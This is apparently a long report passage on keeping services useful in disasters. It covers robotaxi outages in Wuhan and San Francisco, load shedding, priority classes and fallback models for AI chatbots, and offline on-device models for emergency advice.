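Baidu's Apollo Go stopped taking passengers throughout Wuhan on 1 April. Two weeks later, three ministries ordered local authorities across China to inspect their own road tests of automated vehicles and strengthen supervision (Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026)). By the end of the month, the government had also stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The pause also held back Baidu's competitors, although Pony AI and WeRide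 said their services were running normally. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities have since begun issuing permits again.

In August people could again call an Apollo Go car in three outlying districts of Wuhan, though users in one of them complained of long waits with no car available. In November local officials said the company was testing on roads in one district to prepare for a gradual return of commercial service. The outage lasted one evening, but Wuhan still lacked full service almost eight months later. Waymo restored most of its San Francisco service the day after its outage there.

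China also completed a mandatory safety standard for automated vehicles, which takes effect in July 2027. One of its drafters told Xinhua that a car able to drive without a human should try to reach a safe area when it gets into difficulty and stop there without obstructing traffic (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). The June draft also required cars to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance with their own equipment, according to 凤凰网科技. Both requirements address what reportedly went wrong in Wuhan.

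### When is stopping safe?

The failures needed different remedies. San Francisco's cars could still drive and contact the remote team, but a single outside event caused too many of them to send requests at once. More agents or fewer requests would have shortened the wait. Wuhan's cars may have lost their connection to Baidu's computers. If so, more agents would not have helped, and the cars needed a way to get off the road by themselves.

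The Wuhan stoppage happened on an ordinary evening, but it is relevant to disasters. If a lost connection was enough to stop the cars, an earthquake or a long blackout that disabled the mobile network could stop them too, while human drivers were trying to leave on the same roads.

In both cities, much of the harm fell on people who were not using the service. A stopped robotaxi can delay a patient's ambulance. The robotaxi's passenger may be able to walk away and take an ordinary taxi, but the patient has no substitute for the blocked road. The number of stranded passengers is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

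The case for stopping depends on weighing the risk of a crash against the delay to other people. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that an unsure car that drives on without confirmation has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash as bad as ten million minutes of delay. On average, that risk is as bad as ten minutes of delay. If one waiting car delays other people by two minutes in total, it should wait. If hundreds of cars are waiting, and each delays other people by an hour in total because the queues have spread from junction to junction, driving on is better. A rule that is right for one car can therefore be wrong for a fleet. The car's own cameras can't show which case it is in, because that depends on cars several streets away.

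Stopping the cars can still be reasonable when a company doesn't know what has gone wrong. A hundred stationary cars may be safer than a hundred moving ones, especially if the fault could be in the driving software. Wuhan's police reported no injuries, but the cars there stopped in live traffic and some drivers ran into them. On a fast road, even a single car that stops in its lane is in danger. Zhu argues that the cars should have pulled over to the roadside. That is usually the better default for a car that can still steer and detect its surroundings, because it clears the lane without requiring the car to finish its trip.

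Pulling over is harder for a large fleet. Kerb space is limited, a raised road may have no safe place to stop, and cars that all head for the same side street can block it. A company can reduce these problems by parking its cars in small groups before the remote team falls behind. Waymo had some warning in San Francisco. Traffic signals began to go dark five hours before requests to its remote team surged, and its own buildings lost power two hours before the surge.

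## Graceful degradation: doing less instead of stopping

Graceful degradation means continuing with reduced functions or quality instead of stopping. A chatbot provider that runs short of capacity can do this by giving shorter answers, using a smaller model or sending stored replies. A robotaxi that can't get an answer from its remote team has fewer choices and mostly has to stop or drive on. Graceful degradation helps when a surge in demand or a server failure keeps the provider from giving everyone full service, but it doesn't help people who can't reach the provider because their cell site is down.

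Redundancy means keeping spare servers, and failover means moving requests to them when others fail. Both are meant to keep the service as good as before, and both need spare capacity. Brewer (2001) points out in *Lessons from Giant-Scale Services* that if two of five fully loaded servers fail, each of the other three faces five-thirds of the work it can do. In a disaster, more things fail than the designers assumed. *Graceful degradation via versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) presents graceful degradation as a complement to fault tolerance for such cases.

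A safe stop halts a system's work to avoid doing harm. But when a chatbot refuses to answer a question, the refusal itself may endanger a person who needed the answer.

### Plain pages and brownouts

On 11 September 2001, overloaded news websites improvised by simplifying their pages. The Christian Science Monitor's site received up to 450 requests a second but could handle only 50, according to the newspaper's *Online became a lifeline to thousands after terrorist attack*. Like several larger sites, it switched to a stripped-down page. CNN.com cut its home page from 255 kilobytes to about 20, eWeek's *TV Viewers Ultimately Turn To Web* reports, so the same connection could deliver about 12 times as many pages. CNN also added servers, but cascading failures meant that this was not enough by itself (LeFebvre (2001), in *CNN.com*).

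Brewer, chief scientist at the search company Inktomi, had described the choice more formally that summer. He proposed two measures: yield, the share of queries that get an answer, and harvest, the share of the data that each answer draws on. An overloaded service can keep one high by lowering the other. In any disaster, Inktomi planned to search only half its database, which should let the surviving servers answer about twice as many queries.

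Power grid operators sometimes cause a "brownout" by lowering the voltage to prevent a blackout. Klein, Maggio and colleagues (2014) applied the idea to websites in *Brownout*. They marked part of each page as optional, such as an online shop's recommendations, and added a "dimmer" that sets how often the site produces that part. A controller adjusts the dimmer to keep response times down. In their test shop, switching off all recommendations let the site handle 20 times as many users. With the automatic dimmer, the site handled ten times as many, but it still showed recommendations when it had spare capacity.

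Those gains were large because the recommendations took far more computing than the rest of the page. A chatbot has less optional material to remove, since generating the answer takes most of the computing, so its provider has to refuse some questions or use less computing on each answer.

### Who gets an answer

In an example with invented numbers, an AI service can answer 1,000 requests a second with its full model, but 5,000 arrive each second. Of these, 500 are urgent, such as a question about medicine or a flooded road. The service also has a smaller model that needs a fifth of the computing per answer.

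| What the provider does | Urgent requests answered (of 500) | Other requests answered (of 4,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses requests at random | 100, by the full model | 900, by the full model |
| Answers urgent requests first | 500, by the full model | 500, by the full model |
| Switches everyone to the smaller model | 500, by the smaller model | 4,500, by the smaller model |
| Keeps the full model for urgent requests and uses the smaller one for the rest | 500, by the full model | 2,500, by the smaller model |
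| Does the same, and has stored answers to 2,000 of the other requests | 500, by the full model | 4,500, by the smaller model or from storage |

Random refusal leaves 400 urgent requests a second unanswered. Switching everyone to the smaller model answers them all, but it gives the weaker model to the people who would be harmed most by a mistake. The combination in the last row does best, but it depends on assumptions that real services can't fully meet. The provider must know which requests are urgent, refusals and stored answers must use no computing capacity, and nobody may ask again after a refusal or a poor answer.

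### Load shedding and priority classes

Load shedding means deliberately refusing some requests so that the service can answer others, as Japan's phone companies did with calls after the 2011 earthquake. *Handling Overload*, a chapter in Google's handbook for engineers, warns that refusing a request that only looks up one item in memory takes nearly as much work as answering it, and that refusals alone can overload a server. Load shedding suits AI services better, provided that they refuse requests before the model starts processing them, because a model's answer takes far more computing than an error message.

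Google sorts requests between its own systems into four classes. The highest is for requests whose failure would seriously affect users, and the lowest is for work that can tolerate frequent failures and occasional complete outages. When a customer has used up its quota, a server refuses requests in one class only if it is already refusing all requests in the lower classes. Netflix similarly lets requests started by a viewer take capacity from background work, as Mendiratta explains in *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix*.

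In *Niyama*, Goel, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested priority classes on language models. They alternated the load between two and six requests a second for four hours and labelled a random 20% of requests as low priority. Two standard ways of ordering the queue missed the deadline for 82% and 84% of requests, and important requests did no better than the rest. Their system missed the deadline for about 9% of requests overall and for none of the important ones. It postponed low-priority requests instead of refusing them. It also used the processors more efficiently, so priority accounts for only part of the gain. Because the labels were random, the test didn't measure whether a provider would recognise the important requests.

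A provider can avoid labels by favouring short requests, which lets it answer more people with the same computing power. In the tests in *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026), the system never refused a short request, and most of the requests it refused were among the longest. In *Cascade* (2026), such a policy on one large model raised the share of short prompts answered on time from 63% to 83%, but lowered the share for the longest prompts from 34% to 16%. In a disaster, this would favour a quick question about tap water over one from a daughter who has pasted in her father's full medical notes.

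Usage limits should also reflect how much computing each request takes. Google found that queries per second was a poor measure of load because queries vary so much in the resources they use.

### Limits on retries

Google allows at most three attempts per request and lets each client program retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. In the invented example, 5,000 people a second who each tried up to three times would send about 14,000 requests a second. If refusing a request took 1% of the work of a full answer, refusals would use about 13% of the service's capacity. With the 10% limit, the same people would send about 5,500 requests a second, and refusals would use less than 5% of capacity.

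A retry limit protects the service better than it protects the people caught in the surge. Zhang and Wang's small servers stayed stuck after a burst of requests, and they compared several remedies. The table shows the results for their main test model.

| Remedy | Share of the surge's requests answered | Did normal service return within 12 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 52% | No |
| Limit retries to 10% of first attempts | About 53% | Yes |
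| Refuse new requests once 100 are queued or running | About 41% | Yes |
| Hold requests outside the model and answer the newest first | About 94%, many of them late | Yes |
| Connect each retry to the answer already in progress | 100%, nearly half of them late | Yes |

Capping the queue ended the trouble soonest but left the most people from the surge without an answer. The value of a late answer depends on the question. Advice on storing insulin is still useful after five minutes, but advice on whether to drive through rising water may not be.

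Connecting retries works only if the server can tell which earlier request each retry belongs to. When Zhang and Wang tested OpenAI's standard Python library, it numbered each retry but did not send an identifier for the original request unless the developer added one. Fixing this takes little work and no extra processors.

Delays between attempts also help. If every app waits ten seconds, they all retry at once, so engineers add a random amount to each wait. The server can also send an estimated wait. A person who sees "try again in four minutes" can use that time to look for the leaflet in the insulin box.

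### Smaller models and shorter answers

In the invented example, the smaller model can answer all 5,000 requests only if nobody asks twice. Sanabria (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, shows how repeated questions can cancel the saving. If a share q of answers leads the user to ask again, each question needs an average of 1/(1 − q) attempts, so:

Computing time per question = time per attempt / (1 − q)

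In Sanabria's example, the full model takes 100 milliseconds per answer and satisfies every user. The smaller model takes 60, but 60% of its answers disappoint users, and 80% of disappointed users ask again, so the chance of a repeat, q, is 0.48. Counting repeats, each question takes the smaller model an average of 115 milliseconds, so switching to it makes the queue grow faster.

The service can also stay on the smaller model after the surge ends. Sanabria's service can hold 3,000 requests at once, and in quiet periods about 2,000 are in progress on the full model. At the same demand, the smaller model has about 2,300 in progress because people repeat their questions. If engineers set the service to return to the full model when fewer than 2,200 requests are in progress, it never switches back, even though the full model could easily handle the demand.

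These results come from a mathematical model with illustrative numbers. The danger is smaller if the fallback model needs much less computing than the full model. If it needs a fifth as much, as in the invented example, it uses more computing in total only when over 80% of its answers lead to a repeat request. Sanabria also finds that it helps to switch only the users whose tasks a small model does well. If these users make up 30% of traffic, switching them before the surge keeps the service just within capacity.

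*HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's search engine Bing handles overload. Each part of Bing reports how busy it is, and every two minutes a central program chooses one of six settings for the whole product, from full service to the most reduced. At the reduced settings, for example, an AI model that ranks results processes fewer documents. Engineers test each setting beforehand, so an overload doesn't produce an untested combination of reductions.

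In January 2026 the system managed nine surges. The worst reached 2.38 times the usual peak and lowered Bing's relevance score by 0.43 points. In an earlier incident without central control, a spike of less than ten minutes lowered the score by 1.11 points, and results took over four hours to settle. The two events had different causes, so they are only loosely comparable. In planned tests at about twice the usual peak, the score hardly fell even without the new system. The evidence is clearer for one ranking model. The most reduced setting cuts calls to it by 29% and lowers the score by no more than 0.25 points, while skipping the model altogether lowers the score by well over 0.5.

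Users of the two mildest reduced settings had to rephrase their searches 0.1% to 3.5% more often. That is far below the repeat rate in Sanabria's example, though deeper cuts might annoy people more. The same settings reduced Bing's measure of very fresh results by 11% to 15%. Few people would notice on a normal day, but during a flood the newest page may be the one with the evacuation order. A provider that uses such a system would need a separate disaster setting that protects fresh results and cuts something else.

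Shorter answers also save computing power, though not much when the input is a long document, because processing it takes much of the computing. They may omit an important exception, such as a different dose for children. Still, a frightened person reading on a phone with 10% battery may prefer a four-sentence answer to a two-page one.

### Stored answers and stored settings

Many people ask the same questions in a disaster, so a provider can write some answers in advance and send them using almost no computing power. A pharmacist could check the advice on insulin beforehand, which makes a stored answer safer than a new one from a small model. But a mistake in a stored answer reaches everyone who asks that question. The system also has to match questions to answers carefully, because the right answer may differ for opened and unopened insulin.

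Stored information also goes out of date. Brewer describes financial sites that refresh share prices less often when they are overloaded. A disaster service would need a different age limit for each kind of stored answer. Advice on treating a burn can stay valid for years, while a list of open shelters may be wrong within an hour and should show when it was last updated.

A service can apply the same principle to its own settings. If the control plane fails, each server keeps using the last valid settings it received. If Google Cloud's programs had rejected the faulty policy in June 2025 and kept the previous one, most customers would probably have noticed nothing. In Bing's system, each part similarly sets its own level of service if the central program fails.

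The longer the service runs on old settings, the more likely it is to send requests to servers that have since failed, or accept an account that the company has since blocked. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which checks a server may skip. Ignoring usage limits for three hours costs money, but skipping the login check would expose people's private conversations.

### Recognising an emergency

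The simplest way to find urgent requests is to let users mark them with an emergency button. In the invented example, if a tenth of the other users also press it, there are only 950 marked requests for 1,000 places, so all 500 urgent requests get through. If three-tenths press it, there are 1,850 marked requests for those places, and an urgent request has a 54% chance. If everyone presses it, the chance falls to 20%, the same as with random refusal. Urgent users who press the button are therefore never worse off than under random refusal, but people with less urgent questions who honestly leave it alone can end up with no answer.

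The provider could instead have a small program judge the urgency of each question. If it catches 90% of urgent requests and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it flags 900 in all, and every one gets an answer. The 50 urgent requests it misses are then among 4,100 left for the last 100 places, so each has about a 2% chance of an answer, much worse than with random refusal. The missed requests may well come from people who write in a language the program handles badly, or who write calmly, such as someone who asks "How long does insulin keep?" A provider could reduce this harm by reserving some places for random selection.

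Google's method avoids false claims because its own front-end software assigns each request's class, usually according to the kind of request. A chatbot's front end can easily tell a typed question from an overnight batch job, but it would have to read the text to tell a question about insulin from a request for a limerick.

Other signals are harder to fake. A provider could give priority to requests from an area under an official alert, but it would need to know users' locations and would miss a son abroad asking on behalf of his mother in the area. Hospitals and emergency centres could register for priority in advance. The United States has a similar system for phone calls, the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service, which gives approved officials and emergency workers a code that moves their calls ahead of others.

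A provider can also make false claims less attractive. If the emergency button gives only short text answers, with no images, long documents or agent tasks, a student with an essay to finish gains little by pressing it. This seems the most practical option for the general public, especially if the provider also takes the user's location into account.

### Priority for paying customers

AI companies already sort requests, mainly by payment. In 2025 OpenAI offered developers a more expensive "priority" tier and a cheaper "flex" tier that could be slow or briefly unavailable. Anthropic sold priority to customers who committed to spending in advance. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it moved free ChatGPT users to a smaller version of the model when they reached their message limit. The software for priority classes and fallback models therefore exists, but these arrangements gave priority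 to customers who paid for it, which could include a hospital but not a free user in danger.

A company's usual aims may work against people in an emergency. Sanabria quotes a 2026 Anthropic job advert in which the company calls itself "compute-constrained" and says it wants to tie its use of computing more closely to customer retention, customer lifetime value and the experience of people who rely on Claude. In Sanabria's model, the provider first weakens service for the customers whose dissatisfaction would cost it least. Under that rule, a heavy subscriber's research could come before a free user's question about insulin. A provider that wanted to help in disasters would have to count harm to users as well as lost revenue.

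### Is a weaker answer better than none?

It depends on how often the smaller model is wrong, how much harm a wrong answer does and what else the person could do. Let B be the benefit of a correct answer compared with no answer, H the harm of a wrong one and e the chance of a wrong one. The weaker answer is better than nothing if:

e < B / (B + H)

If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model must be wrong less than about 9% of the time to be worth using. If the person has a good substitute, such as a leaflet, a correct answer from the model adds little benefit, so the model has to be more accurate.

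A provider also has to compare the smaller model with a full model that can serve only some people. Suppose, in the invented example, that the smaller model is wrong 5% of the time and the full model 1%. Each second, the smaller model gives 4,750 correct answers and 250 wrong ones, while the full model gives 990 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. The smaller model does more good unless a wrong answer is more than about 16 times as harmful as a correct one is helpful. A wrong answer about charging a phone is very unlikely to be that harmful, but one about a drug dose could quite possibly be. For questions like the second, a provider should keep the full model, use a checked answer, or tell the person whom to call.

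The averages also hide the risk of shared errors, since everyone who moves to the same small model may get the same wrong answer.

### Telling users that quality has dropped

On 11 September 2001, Google added a note to its home page telling people to turn to television or radio for the latest news, because many online news services were unavailable (Pew Research Center). Television and radio could serve any number of people at once. A chatbot could also disclose its limits and direct people elsewhere, with a line above each answer: "We are very busy and using a simpler model. Check medical advice with a pharmacist. If you are in danger, call 112."

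Such a notice lets people decide how far to trust the answer, but it may also lead some to ask again in the hope of reaching the better model, which adds to the load. Saying when full service should return would probably reduce these repeat requests. The notice should appear only when quality has dropped, since people learn to ignore a warning that is always there.

Bing's AI search feature, Copilot Search, reduces its load by first moving its tab to a less prominent position, then removing suggestions and other features, and finally hiding the tab. This prevents new requests without sending anyone an error message. But unless the page explains the change, people who rely on the feature can't tell whether it has failed, moved or closed for good.

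The provider's own staff can overlook reduced service too. Risvik and colleagues describe how a capacity shortage for one model forced Bing into reduced settings every day for more than two weeks. The usual quality figures stayed within their limits, so the shortage looked less serious than it was. Microsoft now tracks how often, how much and for how long the service reduces quality. A chatbot provider that doesn't track this could enter a disaster with its spare capacity already in use.

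## Offline fallback: what a device can do without a network

Most of Digi's customers in Portugal had no signal on the evening of the April 2025 blackout, so a smaller model in a data centre could not have helped them. They could use only what was already on their phones or in their homes.

Offline fallback means functions that still work on a device or site with no outside connection. These may rely on stored information, such as a map or a first-aid guide, or on an on-device model, an AI model small enough to run on a phone, laptop or vehicle. A thin link, such as satellite texting or a chain of small radios, isn't strictly offline, but it can carry a few words when the ordinary network is down, including news that isn't stored on the phone.

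### Stored information

A downloaded map works without a network, and the phone can still find its position on it because GPS only requires the phone to receive satellite signals. The American Red Cross's first-aid app stores its instructions on the phone. Opening a stored page uses hardly any battery, and a person has usually checked the text. The woman with the insulin question could have answered it with a photo of the leaflet taken before the blackout.

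Stored guides fail when their writers didn't foresee the question or when a frightened reader can't find the right page. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, give this as their main reason for putting a language model on the phone, since the model could take a question in the user's own words and fit the answer to the situation.

### How large a model fits on a phone

A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The memory they need is easy to estimate:

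Memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4 | 1 GB |
| 4 billion | 4 | 2 GB |
| 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB |
| 7 billion | 16 | 14 GB |
| 177 billion | 2.54 | 56 GB |

The model also needs working memory for the conversation, and the phone's other software uses memory too. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems*, which compares models on phones, counts a model as small if the model and its working memory fit in 8 GB. The two phones it tests, the iPhone 17 Pro and Galaxy S26 Ultra, each have 12 GB.

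Developers shrink models by storing each parameter less precisely, and four bits is the usual compromise. In *The Battery Price of edge AI*, Guégain and Coignion (2026) tested small models at several precisions. Going from two bits to four roughly doubled average accuracy, while going from four to six added only about a tenth. Four bits also used the least energy per word on both test phones.

Memory limits what cheaper phones can do. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on a Galaxy S25 Ultra, one of the most expensive Android phones. Models of up to about 3 billion parameters were fast enough for conversation, but those with 8 or 9 billion took well over ten seconds to write a short paragraph. In preliminary tests, the models did not run reliably on mid-range or cheap phones.

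A newer method avoids part of the memory limit by keeping most of the model in the phone's storage and loading only the parts needed for each word. *Millie 2* (Krause, 2026) used this method to run a 177-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 18 Pro with 12 GB of memory. The model uses only about 6.7 billion parameters for each word. In a simulation of the phone's restrictions, it scored 91.9% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 90.4% for the uncompressed original. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reports that the larger of Apple's two on-device models now works similarly, keeping 20 billion parameters in storage and using 1 to 4 billion at a time.

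The model still has to be on the phone before the disaster. Krause's model takes up 56 GB, more than a fifth of a 256 GB phone, and nobody could download it over a failing network. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models*, shows that ordinary owners also have to free up more storage.

### Speed, heat and battery

The table estimates how many 300-token answers a phone can write on a full battery if it does nothing else. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and 300 of them make a little over 200 words, enough for a full set of instructions. The figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model come from *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026), and those for the iPhone 14 Pro come from earlier measurements cited in *AgentStop* (2026). The last row uses a more compressed version of Krause's model, which the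 phone ran for an hour.

| Phone | Model size | Tokens per second, sustained | Battery used in the test | Time to write 300 tokens | 300-token answers per charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 1.5 billion | 24 | 5% for 16,380 tokens | 13 seconds | About 1,100 |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 1.5 billion | 10 | 7% for 12,920 tokens | 29 seconds | About 600 |
| iPhone 14 Pro | 2 billion | – | 0.1% for 100 tokens | – | About 330 |
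| iPhone 18 Pro | 177 billion | 8 | 35% for 29,001 tokens | 37 seconds | About 280 |

These are rough estimates. Krause's iPhone reported its charge only in steps of five percentage points, and if the iPhone 16 Pro did the same, its true figure could be far from 1,100. The Galaxy's screen was off, and its settings meant that processing each prompt took a minute and a half before any answer appeared. Still, the estimates suggest that a few questions won't drain a phone's battery. Someone using a fifth of a charge on AI could get about 55 to 220 answers.

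A device can answer far fewer questions per charge if the model reasons at length before it answers. At 5,000 tokens per question, the 177-billion-parameter model would take about ten minutes and use 6% of the battery. A person in a blackout would do better with a short answer from a smaller model, unless the question is hard and she has time. Guégain and Coignion suggest that apps switch to a more economical model as the battery runs down.

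Heat slows phones too. In a test in a 22°C room, the iPhone 16 Pro generated 40 tokens a second at first, but about 40% fewer once it was hot. A phone in a sunny flat with no fan would probably slow down sooner.

*EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an average reading speed of about five tokens a second, so people can't keep up with a model that generates 40. The paper found that generating text a fifth more slowly could yield 40% more text for the same energy in the processor and memory. The saving for the whole phone is smaller, at most 11% in the tests, because the screen and other parts still draw power.

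An offline model can also serve many people at one site. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran their 1.5-billion-parameter model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, with an added AI chip. It drew less than 2 watts, so a large power bank could run it for more than a day. A shelter could offer it over local Wi-Fi, but at seven tokens a second it would produce only about 80 full answers an hour.

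### Tests on first-aid and medical questions

Salvi and colleagues ran the test closest to use in a disaster. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model from 2024, on 5,550 first-aid questions and answers, then gave it 41 new questions. One was what to do if a forearm wound is still bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure. Four large models scored each answer from 0 to 5, with no label showing which version of Gemma had written it. A complete set of steps that an untrained person could follow earned 5, and any dangerous instruction capped the score at 1.

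| Version of the model | Average score | Answers that all four judges flagged as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained on first aid | 1.26 | 6 of 41 |
| Trained on first aid | 2.34 | 4 of 41 |
| Trained, with a stored example added to each question | 2.51 | 4 of 41 |

The gain from the stored examples was small enough to be due to chance. A medical professional who scored 40 of the answers broadly agreed with the judges. On a Pixel 7 Pro in airplane mode, the trained model took an average of 15 seconds to give an answer of about 48 words.

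The marking was strict because it required details from Australian and New Zealand guidelines that the training material often lacked. For example, only three of 4,441 training answers gave the guidelines' ratio of 30 chest compressions to two breaths. A newer model trained on better material could score much higher. The judges flagged answers only for giving one of twelve kinds of dangerous instruction, such as removing a tourniquet or giving water to an unconscious person, and not for missing details.

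About 13% of the best version's ratings were 0 or 1. If those answers were harmful and all the others helped, then by the rule for weaker answers, e < B / (B + H), the model would be worth using only where the harm from a wrong answer is less than about six and a half times the benefit of a right one. If only answers rated 3 or 4 helped, the limit would be about four times. Advice on a sprained ankle might pass this test, but advice on a spinal injury probably would not.

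Giving a small model checked reference text doesn't reliably improve its answers. Okenla (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, tested an Android assistant for maternal health, using two small models with 45 conversations each. Across 74 matched questions, adding passages from a clinically validated store improved 11 answers and left 52 about the same. Four answers got worse because of the added text and seven for unclear reasons. The typical wait was 14 seconds on a phone with 6 GB of memory, a more hopeful result for cheaper phones than Ehsani and colleagues' early tests. *Pocket RAG* (2026) concludes that small models with stored first-aid guidance are good enough to deploy, but it relies on multiple-choice questions and acknowledges that a real emergency is more complicated.

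The gap between small and large models on such questions is hard to estimate, because Salvi and colleagues used large models to judge the answers but did not test them. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, West, Edwards and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five first-aid cases, three times each. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude averaged 2.0 for its first-aid advice and GPT-4o 1.5, and both scored at least 1.9 for safety. Those models are now old, and a three-point scale on five cases can't be compared closely with a six-point scale on 41 questions. The gap is probably wide for a 2-billion-parameter model and may be narrow for one like Krause's, though Krause tested science, coding and reasoning, not first aid.

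These studies all score the text of an answer, and none shows whether a frightened person with bloody hands could follow that text better than a printed card.

### Who owns a phone with a model on it

Gemini Nano, Google's on-device model, was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026 (Android Developers Blog, 2026). ケータイ Watch's *Gemini Nano、使ってますか？* (2026) lists the phones that have it as Google's Pixel phones, Samsung's Galaxy S and Z series, and expensive models from Xiaomi, Sony and Sharp. Android runs on over three billion devices, so fewer than one in 20 has Gemini Nano. ChatGPT's weekly users outnumber the devices with Gemini Nano by more than eight to one.

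Apple has not published a comparable figure. Sohail (2026), in *AI-Capable iPhones Reach New Shipment Record But Cannot Realize Their Full Potential*, puts the number of AI-capable iPhones in the millions, but shipment figures don't show how many people still use them or have turned the feature on.

Even a phone with a model on it may not have an offline chatbot, since the model may only summarise messages or take dictation unless the owner has an app for asking it questions. People with capable phones are mostly those who can afford new ones, and they are more likely than others to own a car, a power bank and a second SIM card.

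### Why a stored model can't say which road is open

If a bridge collapses at 3 pm, the model file on a disconnected phone doesn't change, so even a large model lacks the information to answer whether the bridge is open unless the user reports the collapse. The model can still provide general knowledge, such as that low roads near the river tend to flood first, which may help someone choose a route. It can also use other details the user reports, such as water over the kerb.

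An offline assistant can still give advice that changes slowly, such as first aid, but it should not guess at shelter addresses, tap-water notices or pharmacy opening hours, which may have changed since its last update. Small models often answer these questions fluently without current information, and a wrong address stated confidently could send a family across a flooded town.

### Getting a few current facts through a thin link

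A message of a few hundred characters can name an open shelter or a closed road. Several kinds of link can carry a message that short, but each depends on something a disaster may remove.

| Link | What it needs | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Cell broadcast alert | A cell site with power | One notice to every phone in range, up to 360 characters in the United States and about 1,400 in Europe |
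| Ordinary text message | A cell site and a working core network | 160 characters to one person, with a delay if the network is busy |
| Satellite text | A suitable phone, a clear view of the sky and a service in that country | Short messages to and from one person |
| Radio mesh | Small radios that people bought beforehand | About 200 characters at a time, passed from radio to radio |

Cell broadcast is the channel least affected by crowding, because the mast transmits the notice once and the load is the same however many phones receive it. But officials have to send the notice in time. In the floods around Valencia on 29 October 2024, the regional government sent its phone alert shortly after 8 pm, when water had already filled many streets.

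Satellite links need no local mast. Since 2022, iPhones have been able to text emergency services by satellite, and Apple had extended this to Spain and Portugal before the 2025 blackout. An iPhone owner with no signal in Lisbon could therefore have reached help from outdoors, but could not have used the service to reach a chatbot. SpaceX's Starlink satellites can also act as masts for ordinary phones. T-Mobile began selling this service in the United States in July 2025, and phone companies in Canada, New Zealand and Ukraine offered it by the end of that year. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, the American regulator let SpaceX switch it on early to send emergency alerts to phones in North Carolina.

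A satellite beam has little capacity for a whole city. In early 2024 Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put it at about 7 megabits per second per beam, shared by everyone in a very large area. At 50 kilobytes for a normal chatbot answer, a beam could deliver about 17 answers a second, or 63,000 an hour. If a million people under the beam each asked one question an hour, only about 6% would get a reply. If the provider sent 1 kilobyte of plain text instead, the beam could in theory carry more than 800 answers a second, enough for all of them. Newer satellites should carry more, but the provider can switch to plain text now at little cost.

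Radio mesh networks have far less capacity. Meshtastic, a popular free mesh system, carries about 1 kilobit per second on its standard setting, shared among all the radios within range. A 200-character message takes nearly two seconds to send. If 1,000 households each sent one question and received one answer, the messages would take about an hour, even if no radio had to relay them. A single notice listing the open shelters would reach every household in a few seconds.

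This suggests a division of labour in which officials broadcast a few current facts and the model on each phone applies them to its owner's question. A person could ask in her own language whether her street is in the evacuation zone, without adding to the load on the network. The phone would need to store each alert, which would require some cooperation between phone makers and emergency agencies.

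In Okenla's results, small models sometimes gave worse answers after receiving relevant text. A model that misreads "north of the railway" could turn a correct alert into a dangerous instruction. The phone should therefore always show the original alert above the model's explanation. It should also check who sent the alert, because anyone with a suitable radio might be able to send a false one over an open mesh.

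### The same model on every phone

Phones that run a model locally don't depend on a shared server, but they can still all make the same errors. All four judges flagged the same four of the 41 answers from Salvi and colleagues' best version as dangerous. If every phone ran that model without randomness, everyone who typed one of those four questions would get the same dangerous instruction.

Using phones from different makers may not protect against correlated failure. Google builds its newest Gemini Nano on its Gemma 4 model. Simon reports that Apple describes its larger on-device model as "custom-built in collaboration with Google", and Bhatia (2026), in *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini*, reports that Gemini-powered models also support Apple's new Siri assistant. Nobody outside the companies knows how much their models have in common, so the models may still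 make quite different mistakes. But two neighbours who compare answers from an iPhone and a Pixel shouldn't assume that the answers are independent.

An offline error is also harder to correct. If a chatbot running in a data centre gives bad advice about tap water, the provider can notice the complaints and change the answer for everyone within hours. The provider can't see the answers a model gives on a disconnected phone, and can't update the model until the phone reconnects, by which time the disaster may be over. Small on-device models therefore need more testing on emergency questions before release than models that run on a server.

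A fallback that nobody has tried may not start. The phone may never have downloaded the model, or the app may require a login to open. Rogers customers' phones could have reached another network for emergency calls but didn't switch to it. An owner can find most such faults in five minutes by turning on airplane mode and asking the model a question, as Salvi and colleagues did. Few people are likely to do this unprompted, so a phone maker could build the test into the phone and run it once a year.

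### Radio, paper and neighbours

An offline model is useful only to the extent that it improves on the alternatives, some of which are very good. During the Iberian blackout, people in Spain bought up battery radios and gathered round car stereos to hear the news. One transmitter with a generator can reach millions of listeners. Radio provides the current facts that a stored model lacks, but it can't answer a question about one person's insulin, and national news may include little about a particular street.

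A paper plan needs no power. It can list a family's medicines, a meeting place and phone numbers that people no longer memorize. In November 2024 Sweden began mailing every household a booklet on preparing for crisis or war. A paper plan covers only what someone anticipated, but most disasters raise the same few needs, such as water, warmth, medicines and finding relatives. For those needs, a checked page is safer and quicker to consult than a small on-device model.

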